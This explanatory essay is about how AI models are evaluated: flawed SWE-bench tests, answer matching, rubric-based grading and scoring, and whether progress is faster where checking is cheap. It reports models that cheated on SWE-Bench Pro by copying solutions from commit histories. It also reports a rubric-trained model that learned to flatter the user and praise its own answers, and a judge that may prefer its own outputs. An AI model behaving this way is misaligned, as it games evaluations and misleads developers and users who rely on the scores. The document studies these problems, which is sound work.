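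Tests can also fail correct code or pass faulty code. If they fail a fraction f of correct solutions and pass a fraction g of faulty ones, the average rewards are

correct solutions: 1 − f

faulty solutions: g

If the tests fail 20% of correct solutions (f = 0.2) and pass 10% of faulty ones (g = 0.1), correct solutions earn an average reward of 0.8 and faulty ones 0.1. Training would still favour correct code if these errors were random, but they often follow a pattern. For example, if no test uses an empty file, code that crashes on empty files can pass every time, and training does nothing to discourage it.

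SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, has had problems of both kinds. In each task, a model receives a reported issue from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix. The model's change must pass tests written for the original fix and older tests of the rest of the software. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

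Many faulty tests survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description mentions a single bug, but the task's tests come from a change that fixed three.

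OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If a model could solve none of these from the description alone, it could score at most about 84% without relying on memory, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some of that score may have come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

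OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

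*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full benchmark and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is roughly compatible with OpenAI's audit, which also counted tasks whose tests were too lax. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves about 25% with other faults. If all of those tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 75% without cheating, yet the best had reached 80.3%. The engineers may have been too strict, but some models had also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

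Code that passes every test may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code and some for not fixing the problem.

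The maintainers' decisions were not fully consistent either. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an acceptance rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores. The models might have done better in normal working conditions, because they had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback.

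METR found little sign of tests rejecting good code. Among 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed failed changes, the tests had rejected a valid change in only one. This result may differ from OpenAI's audit because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether the tests had done so. Most of the failed changes in METR's sample may have been wrong. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

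### Matching a known answer

Some questions have a short correct answer that people can word in many ways. Multiple choice makes such questions easy to score, but a model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

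| | Random guessing | Trained on the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

The right options evidently differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which may have made the right one easier to spot. The experiment does not show how often models rely on such clues when they can also see the question.

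Answer matching removes the options from multiple-choice questions. The model answers freely, and a second language model, the matcher, checks whether the answer is equivalent to a reference answer. This is usually easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the matcher doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues tested several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. They used a rule-based program as the standard because it can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The table shows each method's agreement with that standard as Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

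| Method | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters graded far more accurately with a reference answer than a model with 671 billion did without one. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice was wrong, the model being tested got credit for a problem it had failed to solve when answering freely. They also had people grade free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of questions that a simple rule cannot grade. Recent models that graded by comparing each answer with the reference agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Replacing multiple choice with this kind of answer matching changed the rankings of several models.

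Matching a response to a reference answer works only if the question is specific enough to have one correct answer. If a question asks for a prime number above 100 and the reference is 101, a matcher may reject 103, which is also correct. A program that tests whether the number is prime would do better. Matching also repeats any mistake in the reference, and it checks only the final answer. A medical response could match the reference by naming the right drug and still recommend a dangerous dose.

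### Rubrics

Good medical advice rarely comes down to one short answer, but a physician can list points that a reply should include or avoid. A rubric of this kind replaces one overall judgement with many narrower ones. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to score replies in 5,000 health conversations. The benchmark has 48,562 distinct criteria, written with the help of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides whether a reply meets it:

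score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtracts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose of aspirin. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends the unsafe dose, and never asks when the pain began, scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%.

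The researchers tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on whether replies met particular criteria. The average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" was 0.71, compared with about 0.5 for random verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as a typical physician agreed with the others. This agreement supports using GPT-4.1 to judge single criteria, but it doesn't establish that a higher total score means better medical advice. Physicians still had to decide how many points each criterion was worth, and a reply could meet every positive criterion but still contain a harmful sentence that nobody had anticipated.

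A rubric does not remove a judge's biases either. Tencent's TransRubric has a judge list each error in a translation, with its type and severity, before giving a score. *Hy-MT3* used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as the TransRubric judges when comparing systems. The table shows the average TransRubric scores of three of those systems, all in reasoning mode, and their scores on GEMBA, which used an open model from OpenAI as the judge.

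| | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek's model had the highest TransRubric score of any system in the comparison, but GEMBA ranked these three systems in the opposite order from TransRubric. Self-preference could produce this pattern, although the gaps on GEMBA are too small to show which system is best. Even if the totals are biased, the lists of errors are useful because they show developers what to fix. Tencent's previous model made accuracy errors in 56% of a sample of real-world translations, and omitted or added material in 21%.

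Developers also use rubric scores as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained this way scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from practice at satisfying written criteria.

Models can learn to exploit rubrics during training, as they can any metric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rubrics and improved its results on open-ended benchmarks by about five percentage points. In early training runs, however, the model learned to open by praising the user and to comment on how good its own answer was. The researchers studied these outputs and wrote another rubric that penalised both habits. Adding a criterion is easier than retraining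 a metric on new ratings, but someone first has to notice the problem.

### Is progress faster where checking is cheap?

Ryan and colleagues describe a growing divide between open-ended tasks, such as writing, and tasks in mathematics and coding, where rewards are easy to verify. One explanation is that a cheap, reliable check lets developers train a model on a huge number of attempts without paying people to rate them. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics show that this can work very well, but not how much a check speeds up progress.

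METR's study allows a rare direct comparison because tests and maintainers assessed the same models on the same coding tasks. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster. This is weak evidence for the claim, and it compares two standards for the same kind of work rather than two fields.

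Progress is also easier to see on tasks that are easy to check. An improvement from 60% to 70% on 1,000 checked problems is clear, but disagreement among raters could hide an equally important improvement in essays. However, memorised and copied solutions can make progress on checkable tasks look faster than it is, as may have happened on SWE-bench.

Besides tests, coding has a large public record of problems and solutions in open-source projects, and companies will pay for tools that write software. Pure mathematics has much less commercial demand, so models' rapid progress there is better evidence that checking matters. But mathematics also has a large literature of worked solutions for models to learn from. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code, which suggests that models can produce new mathematics without a formal check of every result.

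Translation has no easy check of quality, but it has abundant data and strong demand. It has improved so much that professionals in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment rated a language model's Japanese translations above a human translator's. This result suggests that a field can advance a long way without an easy check, though it doesn't measure the rate of progress.

Skills learned on checkable tasks may also transfer to open-ended ones. DeepSeek-R1 and later reasoning models learned to work through problems step by step partly by training on mathematics and code. Tencent tested ten models on translation with and without their reasoning mode, and every model's average GEMBA score was higher with reasoning, by 1.3 to 7.1 points out of 100. The gains are consistent with transfer, but they could also come from the extra computation that reasoning uses or from the models' training on other material.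 An LLM judge gave the scores, so the scores may not reflect faults that human readers would notice.

A good enough learned metric might make checks less important. Ryan and colleagues report that AutoMetrics worked as well as a verifiable reward when they used it to optimise a system. But that comparison requires a task that already has a check, so it doesn't show whether the metric would work as well on a task without one.
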